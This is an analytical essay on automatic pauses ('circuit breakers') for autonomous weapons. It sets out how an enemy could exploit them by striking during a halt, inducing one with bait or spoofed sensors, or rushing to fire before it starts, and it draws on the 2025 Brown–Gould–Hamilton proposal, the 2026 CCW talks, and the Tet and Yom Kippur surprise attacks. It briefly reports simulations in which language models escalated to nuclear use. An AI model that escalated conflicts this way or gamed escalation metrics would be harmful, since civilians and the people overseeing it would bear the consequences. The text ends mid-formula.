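# How pauses in autonomous warfare could be exploited, and how to design against it

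## How an automatic pause in machine-speed war could be exploited

An automatic pause is a rule that makes a military force stop some or all of its actions once a measured quantity, such as the number of shots its machines fire in a minute, crosses a set level. It is meant to give commanders time to work out what is happening when weapons act faster than people can follow. The idea comes from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too far too quickly. Brown, Gould and Hamilton proposed a battlefield version in 2025. An enemy who learns what triggers the pause may be able to set it off deliberately, and can attack during the pause.

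### Autonomous weapons and flash wars

In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator. The idea is older than AI. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations says in the same article that an anti-personnel mine is in a sense such a weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it. Drones with AI can now pick out a target that nobody chose beforehand. According to activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that can strike on their own have appeared in some conflict zones, but not yet widely.

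A flash war is a rapid escalation caused by automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Suppose a patrol drone classifies a foreign ship's sudden turn as the start of an attack and fires. The ship's defences fire back at once, and the drone's network registers the salvo as hostile and releases more drones. Every machine has followed its rules, but the two navies are at war before an officer on either side has read the first alert.

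The name copies the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a large automated sell order entered the US stock index futures market, fast trading programs sold in response to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9 percent below its opening level, mostly within minutes. Futures prices stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers suspended trading for five seconds, and share prices recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The comparison appeals to people who worry about autonomous weapons largely because of that five-second pause.

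Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a flash war is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the ways AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers, but adds that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not exist yet, and that the dangers might instead make decision-makers more careful. Horowitz also describes a night in 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. A pause is meant to give someone in Petrov's position time to question what the machine reports.

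### The parts of a pause

Four features define a pause (or halt): what triggers it, whom it binds, what it stops and how it ends.

The trigger is the event or measured level that starts the halt. A circuit breaker is a rule that starts the halt automatically at a set level. A negotiated ceasefire instead takes effect at a set time, often hours or days after it is announced, so both sides know exactly how long they have before it starts. With a circuit breaker, they can only estimate how close the halt is, but their own actions bring it closer.

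A unilateral halt binds only the side whose rules start it, while a mutual halt is meant to bind both sides at once. But if one side's machines receive the order two minutes late, or never, the other side has in practice halted alone.

Engineers distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational machines. When something goes wrong, a fail-safe machine stops or enters a harmless state, as a lift does when its cable slackens, while a fail-operational machine keeps its essential functions running, as an airliner must. A weapon that switches off entirely cannot harm others, but it may also be unable to defend itself. Some designs would therefore use a defence-preserving halt, which stops attacks but keeps sensing and self-defence running.

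A timer, a human order or a recovery rule can end the halt. A recovery rule is a set of conditions that must hold before the system gets its permissions back. A timer is simple, but an opponent who knows its length can plan around it.

### Three exploits

Suppose two navies, Blue and Red, face each other across a strait, each with several hundred armed drones. Blue has a circuit breaker. If its drones fire more than 200 weapons in one minute, they all stop attacking and circle for fifteen minutes while officers review the situation.

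Red's simplest exploit is to strike during the halt. It holds back half its drones during the opening exchange, waits until Blue's drones begin to circle, then sends in the reserve. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone covers more than 37 kilometres in fifteen minutes, more than the width of the Strait of Dover. Blue's losses depend on which systems it left running and how much a single blow can destroy. Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. By the same reasoning, a force can accept a pause only if it could still fight after fifteen minutes of attack.

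Reconstitution is a slow form of the same exploit, in which a side uses a pause to rebuild its force by rearming, repairing, recruiting and repositioning. If Blue and Red stop for three weeks rather than fifteen minutes, Red can replace its lost drones, move launchers closer to the shore and chart where Blue's ships are anchored, all without firing a shot. It can then resume fighting from a better position. Much of this may be legal under the terms of the truce.

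Red could also trigger the halt on purpose, which is called an induced halt. Suppose Red sends sixty cheap, unarmed motorboats at Blue's patrol line. Blue's drones fire four weapons at each, the count reaches 240 within the minute, past the limit of 200, and the circuit breaker stops Blue's whole force just as Red's real attack begins. Red might not even need the boats if it can corrupt the count. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or spoof early-warning algorithms, and the sensors behind a circuit breaker seem vulnerable to the same attacks. A state or armed group outside the conflict could then halt one side for reasons of its own. Blue can raise its limit to 2,000 so that Red needs more boats to trigger a halt, but a genuine flash war could then grow ten times as large before the circuit breaker stops it.

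The remaining exploit needs no trick, because people who expect a halt have a reason to act before it starts. Suppose Blue and Red have agreed on a mutual halt that begins when their combined fire passes 500 weapons a minute, and the rate is now 400. Red's commander has planned a missile strike for dusk. The strike is worth 10 if it goes ahead then, 7 if it goes now, and nothing if the halt comes first. If the probability that the halt begins before dusk is *p*, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*), so firing now is better if *p* exceeds 0.3. Firing the missiles raises the rate, which raises *p* for Blue's commander, who faces a similar choice. This is the magnet effect, in which the approach of a halt speeds up the behaviour that triggers it. Economists have looked for it around trading halts.

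The magnet effect is especially troubling because it can occur even if nobody in the example wants a wider war. Horowitz defines strategic stability as a condition in which opponents who both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. A halt can create that pressure in the last minutes before it takes effect.

Which of these dangers matters most depends on whether the halt is unilateral or mutual. If only Blue halts, Red breaks no promise by attacking, and it gives up only the bait to induce the halt. Red has little reason to attack earlier, since it does better by waiting until Blue has stopped, though Blue's own commanders may rush to act if they see their machines about to stop. Under a mutual halt, Red must cheat in order to strike, and inducing the halt stops its own attack too. Inducing the halt therefore helps Red only when it benefits from a delay, for instance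 because it is losing or has just seized something it wants to keep. The rush to act early gets worse, however, because both sides face the same deadline.

### International talks in late 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a decision to negotiate binding rules.

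*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from the advocacy group Lex International, traces how the draft mandate changed on the final night. At about 2 a.m., the mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the inclusion of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

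*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, to write a document on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group will report to the treaty's parties and recommend whether the document should be a binding protocol. This goes further than its previous task, which was only to collect elements for such a document. But the group also works by consensus, so the states that resisted a treaty this time can do so again.

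Their reasons differ somewhat. The United States told the conference that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. That position leaves little room for a mutual halt, which requires opponents to accept the same trigger. Most governments want to go further. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

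The conference did endorse a set of points that the experts had agreed on in September. One of them, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, is that states should be able to stop or disable their autonomous weapons as far as feasible. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2026), called for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner", or that carry mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the negotiators to keep the ability to deactivate in the text. These measures let a state halt its own weapons, but they don't make an opponent stop at the same moment. The experts also agreed that states should limit how long and over what area such weapons operate. That is sensible, but a time limit also triggers a halt, and an enemy who learns the limit can wait for it to run out.

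Even a working off switch depends on the weapon behaving as its owner expects. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict, and complained that the experts had left this ban out despite wide support.

Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would be more modest than a treaty and modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy. The suggestion does not include a pause, but opponents would probably need a channel like this before they could agree on one.

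### Evidence from analogous cases

No automatic pause between opponents is publicly known to be in force or to have been tested in war. The evidence on the three exploits therefore comes from similar cases, such as truces, trading halts and machines that outsiders can force to stop. Four tests help to judge how far the lessons from each case apply to a pause between autonomous forces.

Trading programs act in thousandths of a second, as autonomous weapons might, whereas armies in a conventional war need hours or days to exploit a truce. Such truces can still show what people want to do with a pause, but they are a poor guide to how much people could do in fifteen minutes.

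Trading halts also depend on a central authority. In 2010 the Chicago exchange could stop every trader in its futures market at once because all the orders ran through its computers. Nobody has that power over two warring states, so a mutual halt depends on each side's willingness to comply and how much it suspects the other. For this reason, truces are a much better guide than trading halts.

An even sharper difference between war and finance is that some financial losses can be reversed. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and investors who had sold at the bottom in those trades got their shares back. If a trading halt comes too late or at the wrong moment, the authorities can repair some of the damage. A military pause has to work the first time because nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

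The last test is whether each side can see what the other has halted. Traders know at once that a market has closed, but a navy watching enemy drones circle over a strait cannot tell from their flight path whether their weapons are off, whether they would still fire if attacked, or whether their software will resume the attack in a minute.

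## A 2025 proposal for an automatic battlefield pause

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton proposed an automatic battlefield pause in *Preventing a flash war* (2025), an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Brown commands a US infantry battalion, Gould is a mathematician who used to work for an investment firm, and Hamilton, a former bond trader and artilleryman, teaches military ethics at Oxford. They describe what would set off the pause, whom it would bind and what would keep running during it, and they admit two serious problems with it. They give no formula, trigger level or test results.

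### How the breaker would work

The authors doubt that human oversight can prevent a flash war, since even a commander who has a few minutes to decide may approve whatever the software recommends. They add that people can make matters worse, as human investors did in the flash crash of 2010 when they also sold and deepened the fall. They expect a system built to win battles to lean towards escalation, much as each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The authors conclude that the pause must be automatic and must stop every side.

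The circuit breaker would depend on an "escalation metric", a measure of how intense the conflict has become. Suggested inputs are the increase in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would oblige states to build the breaker into all their military AI. If the fighting escalated too rapidly, the breaker would temporarily pause or scale back the offensive use of all autonomous weapons and AI decision support systems, which propose targets and plans to human commanders. Intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

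The pause stops only offensive action, so a halted force could presumably still defend itself. However, the proposal doesn't define "offensive". Shooting down an incoming missile is plainly defence, but destroying the launcher before it fires again could count as offence or defence. The proposal also sets no length for the pause and no rule for ending it.

### What the metric would count

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in simulated wars and scored their actions for escalation. A non-violent escalation scores 12 points, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60, so five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear attack. A scale like this is useful for comparing models, but on a battlefield an opponent who knew the weights could look for the moves that gain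 the most ground per point.

A more basic weakness of the inputs Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest is that they change slowly. Suppose Blue's and Red's drones are already over the strait when a misread turn sets them firing at one another. Five minutes later, hundreds of drones have been shot down, but no new combatants have arrived, no new front has opened and both sides are still using the weapons they started with. The metric has barely moved, even though this is the kind of event it is meant to catch. Rate of fire would be a better input, though Red could inflate that count with cheap motorboats.

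The suggested inputs also don't distinguish an attack from the response to it. If Red seizes a small island with troops it already had nearby, the metric may hardly rise. Blue then sends reinforcements from two other bases, with aircraft and artillery not used before in the conflict, and all three inputs jump. The breaker trips and stops Blue's counterattack while Red still holds the island. Red therefore doesn't need the metric to stay below the trigger throughout, as long as Blue's response is what pushes it over.

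### No exchange to halt both sides

According to the 2025 proposal, traditional circuit breakers are impractical in combat because war has no counterpart to a stock exchange's central control. The proposal would instead use a treaty to put the same rule inside every machine. It cites as a precedent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on chemical weapons.

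A shared rule still produces a one-sided halt if the two sides measure differently. Suppose the limit is 500 weapons a minute. Blue's sensors count 510 and Red's count 480, because smoke hides part of the fight from Red. Blue stops and Red doesn't, even though Red has complied with the treaty. To prevent this, the two navies would need a shared count or a signal that makes one side's halt trigger the other's, and either would have to work despite jamming.

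Compliance is also harder to check than with chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors can watch a stockpile burn, but a circuit breaker is software, and a state could show inspectors one version of the code and load another for battle. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) discuss a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control: the transparency that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses for the other side to exploit. A circuit breaker is an extreme case because Blue would have to show Red what triggers it to prove that it works, and Red could use that knowledge to set it off.

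Even a treaty that everyone obeyed would leave out a large part of each force. The breaker acts on autonomous weapons and decision software, so ordinary artillery and crewed aircraft could go on fighting unless commanders ordered them to stop too. A halt would then weaken the more automated side more, giving its opponent a standing reason to provoke one.

International politics have become less favourable to the idea since 2025. The proposal was written in the hope that the United States would take the lead, but Washington has since helped to block talks on binding rules. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States, China, Russia and Israel even refused to sign a voluntary joint declaration at the third summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain. However, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office could simulate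 escalation and test circuit breakers, as the proposal suggests, without a treaty. That could be well worth doing, provided that one team in the simulation is ordered to exploit the pause.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that war can have a circuit breaker. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said there was no good way to reproduce the markets' circuit breakers in warfare: "There's no rough way to call timeout." He had made the same point in a 2018 CNAS article. A heading in the interview summary posted by the host, Rodriguez, calls circuit breakers "vital", which is hard to reconcile with Scharre's comments about pausing a war.

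Scharre also argued that a physical war would leave people some time. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos several hours, and a ground invasion at least days. AI will not change those limits much. But he thinks a conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes. If he is right, the case for an automatic pause is strongest for cyber weapons and for drones already within range of each other. Those forces could also do the most damage during a short halt.

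### The aggressor who stays below the trigger

The authors also concede that a breaker could favour an aggressor that achieves its main aims without setting it off. They make three replies.

The proposal includes metrics that pick up subtler forms of aggression. These would help against an enemy who takes territory a little at a time, but a more sensitive metric is also easier to trip, both by accident and on purpose. An enemy can still act below whatever threshold the designers choose, and Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some idea of how much damage that could allow. Payne had language models play out nuclear crises on a numbered scale, with tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out strategic nuclear war at 1,000. Anthropic's Claude passed 450 in 86 percent of its games and never started an all-out war. The simulation had no breaker to evade, so this is not evidence of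 gaming, but a breaker set at 1,000 would not have stopped any of Claude's nuclear strikes.

The proposal is also meant to let defenders respond in proportion without risking further escalation. This is sensible in principle but hard to automate, because a machine has to judge how much force it received before it can return the same amount. If each side slightly overestimates and answers with 10 percent more than it took, the force grows to 2.6 times its starting level after ten exchanges and more than 17 times after thirty. If each side aims instead for 90 percent of what it received, the fighting dies down. A rule of proportional response would therefore have to err on the low side, and a defender under real attack would lose by following it. The machines would also need to know which side was defending, and the two governments will rarely agree on that.

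The article's last reply is that some short-term tactical defeats are acceptable because the pause "ensures" that a skirmish does not quickly become a wider war. That is too strong. A defender may well accept the loss of a patrol boat during a pause, but losing an island or a port would give it a new reason to widen the war. To show how time pressure makes commanders defer to machines, the article uses hypothetical cases of Chinese paratroopers on their way to Taiwan and Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian land between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. In both cases, the attack is deliberate and the first hours matter a great deal, so a pause would mostly help the invader.

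### Other proposals for military circuit breakers

The idea is at least ten years older than the article. Defense One (2015) published an argument that testing can only harden an autonomous weapon against known risks, that some failures will always occur, and that the trading halts after the flash crash pointed towards a solution. It also described the person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker", with Stanislav Petrov as the model. This early version discusses enemy hacking and spoofing at length, but as a reason for having a fail-safe rather than as a threat to it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would replace the human breaker with an automatic one because they expect the person to be too slow or too trusting.

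The fullest proposal since theirs concerns cyber warfare. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (2026), Wilson and Donnelly propose a stand-alone software module to monitor the intensity of the fighting independently of the attacking AI. It would set fixed numerical limits on measures such as the rate of requests between programs, the number of user accounts the system automatically shuts down, or the number of counterattacks it launches per second. Past the limit, all offensive action would stop and the system would stay in a "half open" state until a person had reviewed it. In ordinary software, a half-open circuit breaker lets a few trial requests through to test whether the fault has cleared. Wilson and Donnelly don't explain what theirs would let through, and they rely largely on blog posts and trade magazines for this part of the argument.

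Wilson and Donnelly's inputs suit a flash war better than those of Brown, Gould and Hamilton because they measure speed directly. But each organisation would set its own limits, so the halt is unilateral. An attacker also has considerable influence over every input. For example, anyone who can make a thousand accounts look compromised can make the system shut them down. Wilson and Donnelly do not discuss gaming of the breaker, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that an enemy could manipulate an autonomous network defence by feeding it corrupted data, or that the defence might overreact to something harmless.

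Brown, Gould and Hamilton discuss only one way to game the pause, in which an aggressor stays below the threshold that triggers it. Neither they nor Wilson and Donnelly consider an enemy who triggers the pause on purpose, or commanders who rush to fire before it begins.

Other writers propose smaller measures. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes systems that pause a single engagement when they detect civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. An enemy could abuse these systems too, but would gain only that one engagement. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* calls for testing military AI before deployment and for a standing channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. CNAS (2024) recommends rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft that build on existing maritime and air safety rules. These last two plans don't stop machines automatically,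 so an enemy can't use them to trigger a pause, but they also don't help when a fight ends before anyone can make a call.

### When it pays to strike during a halt

A small calculation shows what a pause would have to achieve to be safe against a deliberate strike. All the numbers in it are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose Blue and Red have agreed on a mutual halt, and that a strike on a fully halted Blue would gain Red 100. The expected penalty for striking is 30, which might be a 50 percent chance of a punishment worth 60. Blue keeps a share *d* of its defence live during the halt, and Red's gain shrinks in proportion. Striking then pays when

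(1 − *d*) × 100 > 30,

that is, when *d* is below 0.7. If Blue keeps half its defence running, Red gains 50, pays 30 and comes out 20 ahead. If Blue keeps four fifths running, Red gains only 20 and ends up 10 worse off than if it had honoured the halt.

Real defences don't weaken so evenly. Blue could leave 70 percent of its equipment on and still be helpless if the 30 percent it switched off included its radars. The share *d* makes most sense as the fraction of an attack's value that the live defences would prevent.

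The threshold is 1 minus the penalty divided by the gain, so a heavier penalty lets Blue switch off more of its defence. Blue is safe with 40 percent of its defence live if the penalty is 60, but needs 90 percent if the penalty is 10. The expected penalty also depends on whether outsiders can tell who broke the halt. If confusion over who fired first cuts the chance of a penalty of 60 from 50 percent to 20 percent, the expected penalty falls from 30 to 12 and the threshold rises from 70 percent to 88 percent.

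*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores ways for the United States to commit itself not to strike first with AI-derived weapons, and two of them would raise the penalty. Under an escrow scheme, the country would hand valuable resources to third parties and forfeit them if it broke its word. If Red had deposited something worth 50 and had an 80 percent chance of losing it, the penalty would rise by 40, to 70, and Blue would need only 30 percent of its defence live. Automatic degradation would destroy or lock key national assets as soon as sensors detected a first strike by their owner. This penalty is heavy, but it adds a new trigger that an enemy could exploit by faking evidence of a first strike, making the country wreck its own assets. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes these mechanisms as speculative and says Washington would be very unlikely to accept them today.

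Blue can also halt fewer units, which reduces what Red can gain from a strike. If the breaker halts only the tenth of Blue's force that is caught up in the exchange, a strike on those units gains Red at most 10, even if they switch off completely. That is less than the penalty of 30. After 2010, stock markets similarly added breakers for individual shares to those that stop the whole market. But a flash war could spread to the units that are still running.

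The threshold rises steeply when only Blue halts. Suppose that, of Red's original loss of 30, 25 came from the sanctions and lost trust that would follow breaking the agreement, and 5 from the drones it would lose in the attack. With no agreement to break, Red would lose only the 5, so Blue has to keep 95 percent of its defence live. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues more broadly that, without verifiable international commitments, one-sided ethical limits on military AI burden the state that adopts them and don't bring the wider benefits that would justify the burden.

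Finally, let Red be able to provoke the halt with bait that costs 5.

| Illustration | Penalty | Cost of bait | Striking pays when *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual halt, weak penalty | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mutual halt, base case | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Mutual halt, strong penalty | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mutual halt that Red provokes | 30 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Only Blue halts | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Only Blue halts, and Red provokes it | 5 | 5 | 0.90 |

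The bait lowers the threshold a little, because staging it reduces Red's gain, but it also lets Red choose when to strike. Suppose Blue keeps half its defence live under a mutual halt, so that a strike gains Red 20. If accidents trip the breaker one day in a hundred, Red gets three or four such openings a year, on days it cannot predict and when its fleet may be in port. By giving up 5 to stage the bait, Red can strike at dawn tomorrow with every ship in position, for a net gain of 15.

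Bait may also fail. If Red loses the 5 either way and attacks only when the halt comes, provoking it is worthwhile if the chance of success times 20 exceeds 5, which means the bait has to work more than one time in four. Concealing the trigger might push the odds below that. When only Blue halts, the same strike nets 45, and even bait that works one time in eight is worth using.

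## Attacks timed to a truce or holiday: Tet 1968 and October 1973

In 1968 North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, launched a surprise attack on South Vietnam's cities during a truce for Tet, the lunar new year. In 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish calendar. In both cases a large part of the defending army was at home. Its leaders received signs of an attack and had hours or days to react, rather than minutes, but they were slow to call the soldiers back. A halted drone fleet could put its owner in a similar position.

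### The Tet truce of 1968

The Viet Cong had announced a seven-day truce for Tet in 1968 and the allies a 36-hour one, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Fighting Subsides In North As Tet Approaches*. The Viet Cong truce had little effect. The CIA reported widespread fighting over the weekend of 27 January, when the truce began.

General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, would have preferred no truce. *Staying the Course*, the US Army's official history of this phase of the war (Villard, 2017), describes how he pressed South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to cancel or shorten it. Thieu refused at first because he feared a popular backlash. He then cancelled the truce in the far north, where Westmoreland expected the main attack, and cut it from 48 hours to 36 elsewhere. He also promised to keep half the army on duty over the holiday, up from about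 a fifth in a normal year. Even so, nearly 400,000 soldiers were on leave when the attacks began. About half the troops had gone home in much of the country, as had three quarters of those in the Mekong Delta, where there had been few warning signs.

Hanoi's leaders settled on the Tet holiday in October 1967, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Tet*, but chose the exact hour only on 14 January. They knew that breaking their own truce might anger the city-dwellers they hoped would rise up against the government. By Villard's account, they accepted that risk because they expected more than half of South Vietnam's soldiers to be away.

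A mix-up over the calendar then lost the attackers much of their surprise. The order was to attack at midnight between the first and second days of Tet. By Hanoi's calendar that was the night of 30 January, but most southern commanders used a different calendar, which put it a night earlier. Hanoi sent a correction, but many units had already switched off their radios so that the allies could not locate them, and they attacked a day early. A mutual halt that depends on a signal could fail in the same way, because a force about to attack has good reason to switch off its receivers.

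In the coastal city of Nha Trang, mortar rounds landed forty minutes after the truce began. Colonel Jonathan Ladd, the American officer in charge of defending the US bases there, raised the alert and sent up aircraft to drop flares. They revealed nothing, and after thirty quiet minutes he cancelled the alert. By then Viet Cong and North Vietnamese troops were already attacking South Vietnamese positions on the other side of the city. The local police had learned of the plan from a captured agent a day or so earlier, but their report sat on a desk and reached Ladd's headquarters only after the battle. A halted force could make the same mistake if it cancelled alerts after a set number of quiet minutes and its sensors covered only part of the fighting.

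The allies called off the whole truce at 9.45 a.m. on 30 January. The newspaper Dawn reported that day that the attackers had entered nine cities. Westmoreland alerted all American forces, and the garrison of Saigon, the capital, had most of a day to prepare. Recalling soldiers from leave took longer. Commanders tried to reach them by telephone, but some didn't get the message right away and others struggled to travel back.

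The main wave came that night. Villard says Hanoi assigned about 85,000 troops to the first attacks, while Smithsonian Magazine gives 67,000. The attackers struck 36 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals and five of its six autonomous cities, including Saigon, where a small squad broke into the grounds of the US Embassy. The attacks were poorly coordinated. Moïse, in *The myths of the Tet Offensive*, points out that some towns were not attacked until 1 February or later, and that the premature attacks made it much harder for units that kept to the schedule to achieve surprise.

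The offensive failed militarily. The population did not rise up, the South Vietnamese army did not collapse, and the attackers lost most of what they had taken within about a week, although the battle for Hue, the old imperial capital, lasted until late February. Moïse agrees with the usual verdict that Tet was a military defeat and a political victory for the communists, but he rejects the idea that it was short or that American casualties were light. American combat deaths reached 2,124 in February, more than in any earlier month of the war, and 2,169 in May. He blames much of the communists' loss on their decision, three weeks in, to keep attacking. In the United States, support for the war fell sharply, and on 31 March President Lyndon Johnson limited the bombing of the North and announced that he would not seek re-election.

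The truce helped the attackers get into the cities but did not give them the strength to stay there. A similar weakness in an attacker would give a halted drone fleet less protection. Hanoi needed to hold ground for weeks while its opponents recovered, but an enemy who can destroy halted drones and their control stations in fifteen minutes does not need to hold ground at all.

### Yom Kippur, 1973

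Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since 1967 and guarded it with a small regular force. Its plans assumed that Military Intelligence would give about 48 hours' warning of a war, enough time to call up the reservists who made up most of the army.

The forts of the Bar-Lev Line, along the Suez Canal, were thinly held. The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* reports that they held 450 soldiers, with 44 artillery pieces and 90 tanks near the canal and another 200 tanks a few hours away. Across the canal, Israeli analysts counted 1,350 Egyptian tanks and 2,000 guns, and estimated 100,000 troops. The men in the forts came from a second-line reserve unit, the Jerusalem Brigade. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse*, they had packed playing cards and fishing poles for a quiet month, and headquarters assured them that the Egyptians were only on exercise.

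The holiday explains only a small part of this weakness. Israel's defence plan called for some 800 infantry in the forts, so even a full garrison would have been outnumbered by more than a hundred to one. The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and cancelled all leave, although the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war extremely unlikely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, a study of how Israel's leaders managed risk, concludes that Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, misjudged how hard the regulars would find it to hold out until the reserves arrived. Israel had not yet called up those reserves, and deciding to do so took much of the time that remained.

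A reliable warning reached Israel at 4 a.m. on 6 October, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. It gave the time of the attack as 6 p.m., but the attack began at about 2 p.m. Israel's leaders spent about five hours deciding how to respond before mobilisation began. Elazar asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, for a pre-emptive air strike and a large call-up. Dayan wanted a smaller call-up and opposed the strike because he expected it to make Israel look like the aggressor. Meir refused the strike. When mobilisation began, the leaders thought they had nine hours left, but they had about five. The first reservists were just reaching their bases when the shelling began.

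Some writers argue that the holiday helped Israel mobilise. Most reservists were at home or in synagogue, so their units knew where to find them, and Jewish News' *40th anniversary of the Yom Kippur war* says people have described this as "hugely decisive". The roads were also clear. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes Meir driving to her office that morning through streets empty except for a few people walking to prayers. But the radio was off the air for the fast, so the army could not simply broadcast its call-up, and messengers went from synagogue to synagogue instead. The empty roads probably saved some time, but it is hard to say how much.

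A similar argument applies to machines. If a halt sends Blue's drones to known holding points and clears its radio channels, Blue can restart them faster than if they were scattered across the strait, but Red also knows where to aim.

Egypt's first 8,000 men crossed the canal in rubber boats within half an hour of the opening bombardment, and within days its army held a strip of the far bank. Israel later recovered and crossed the canal in the other direction. But the attack still gave Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, the shock he had wanted to restart diplomacy, which mattered more to him than territory.

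### False alarms

In the spring of 1973, reports reached Israel that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Elazar prepared for war and called up some reservists, at great expense. Zeira thought an attack unlikely, and none came. When signs of an attack appeared again in the autumn, senior officers were slow to question Zeira, who had been right in May.

Egypt massed troops at the canal before the October 1973 attack, but it held a large exercise there every autumn and had announced this one well in advance. On 4 October it also announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers. That night Israel learned that the Soviet Union was flying its officials' families out of Cairo and Damascus, and no one in the high command could find a convincing reason. By 5 October, five of Military Intelligence's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the leaders who relied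 on the agency's official estimate didn't know that. King Hussein of Jordan may also have warned Meir before the war, but Brookings' *Enigma* describes what he told her as controversial to this day.

It isn't clear that the May alarm was false, because Israel's preparations may have persuaded Egypt to wait. When no attack comes, a defender can't tell whether its mobilisation deterred one or none was planned, so it doesn't know whether its trust in the alarm should rise or fall.

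The Americans in Vietnam discounted warnings for a different reason. From October 1967 the allies captured several documents announcing a general offensive and an uprising in the cities. But the communists had been talking about such an uprising since 1964, and Westmoreland's headquarters dismissed one of the documents as propaganda to inspire the troops. On 23 January he warned of possible attacks across the country, but he took them for a diversion from Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base in the north. His intelligence chief, Phillip Davidson, said later that the real plan was "so preposterous" that even if he had known it, he could hardly have convinced anyone.

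General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the American forces around Saigon, noticed that his troops near the border were meeting fewer enemy soldiers than expected while enemy radio traffic near the capital was growing. He didn't know when or where the enemy would strike, but on 10 January he persuaded Westmoreland to let him pull units back toward Saigon. According to the 7RAR Association, an Australian veterans' group, 27 battalions were close to the city when the attack came, and Weyand's decision may have been the most important of the battle.

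A simple formula shows how quickly harmless alarms can wear down trust. Suppose an officer must decide whether each halt of Blue's drones hides a real attack. The officer starts with no idea how often halts do, and learns only from experience. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, the chance that the next halt is real after *n* harmless ones is

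1 / (*n* + 2).

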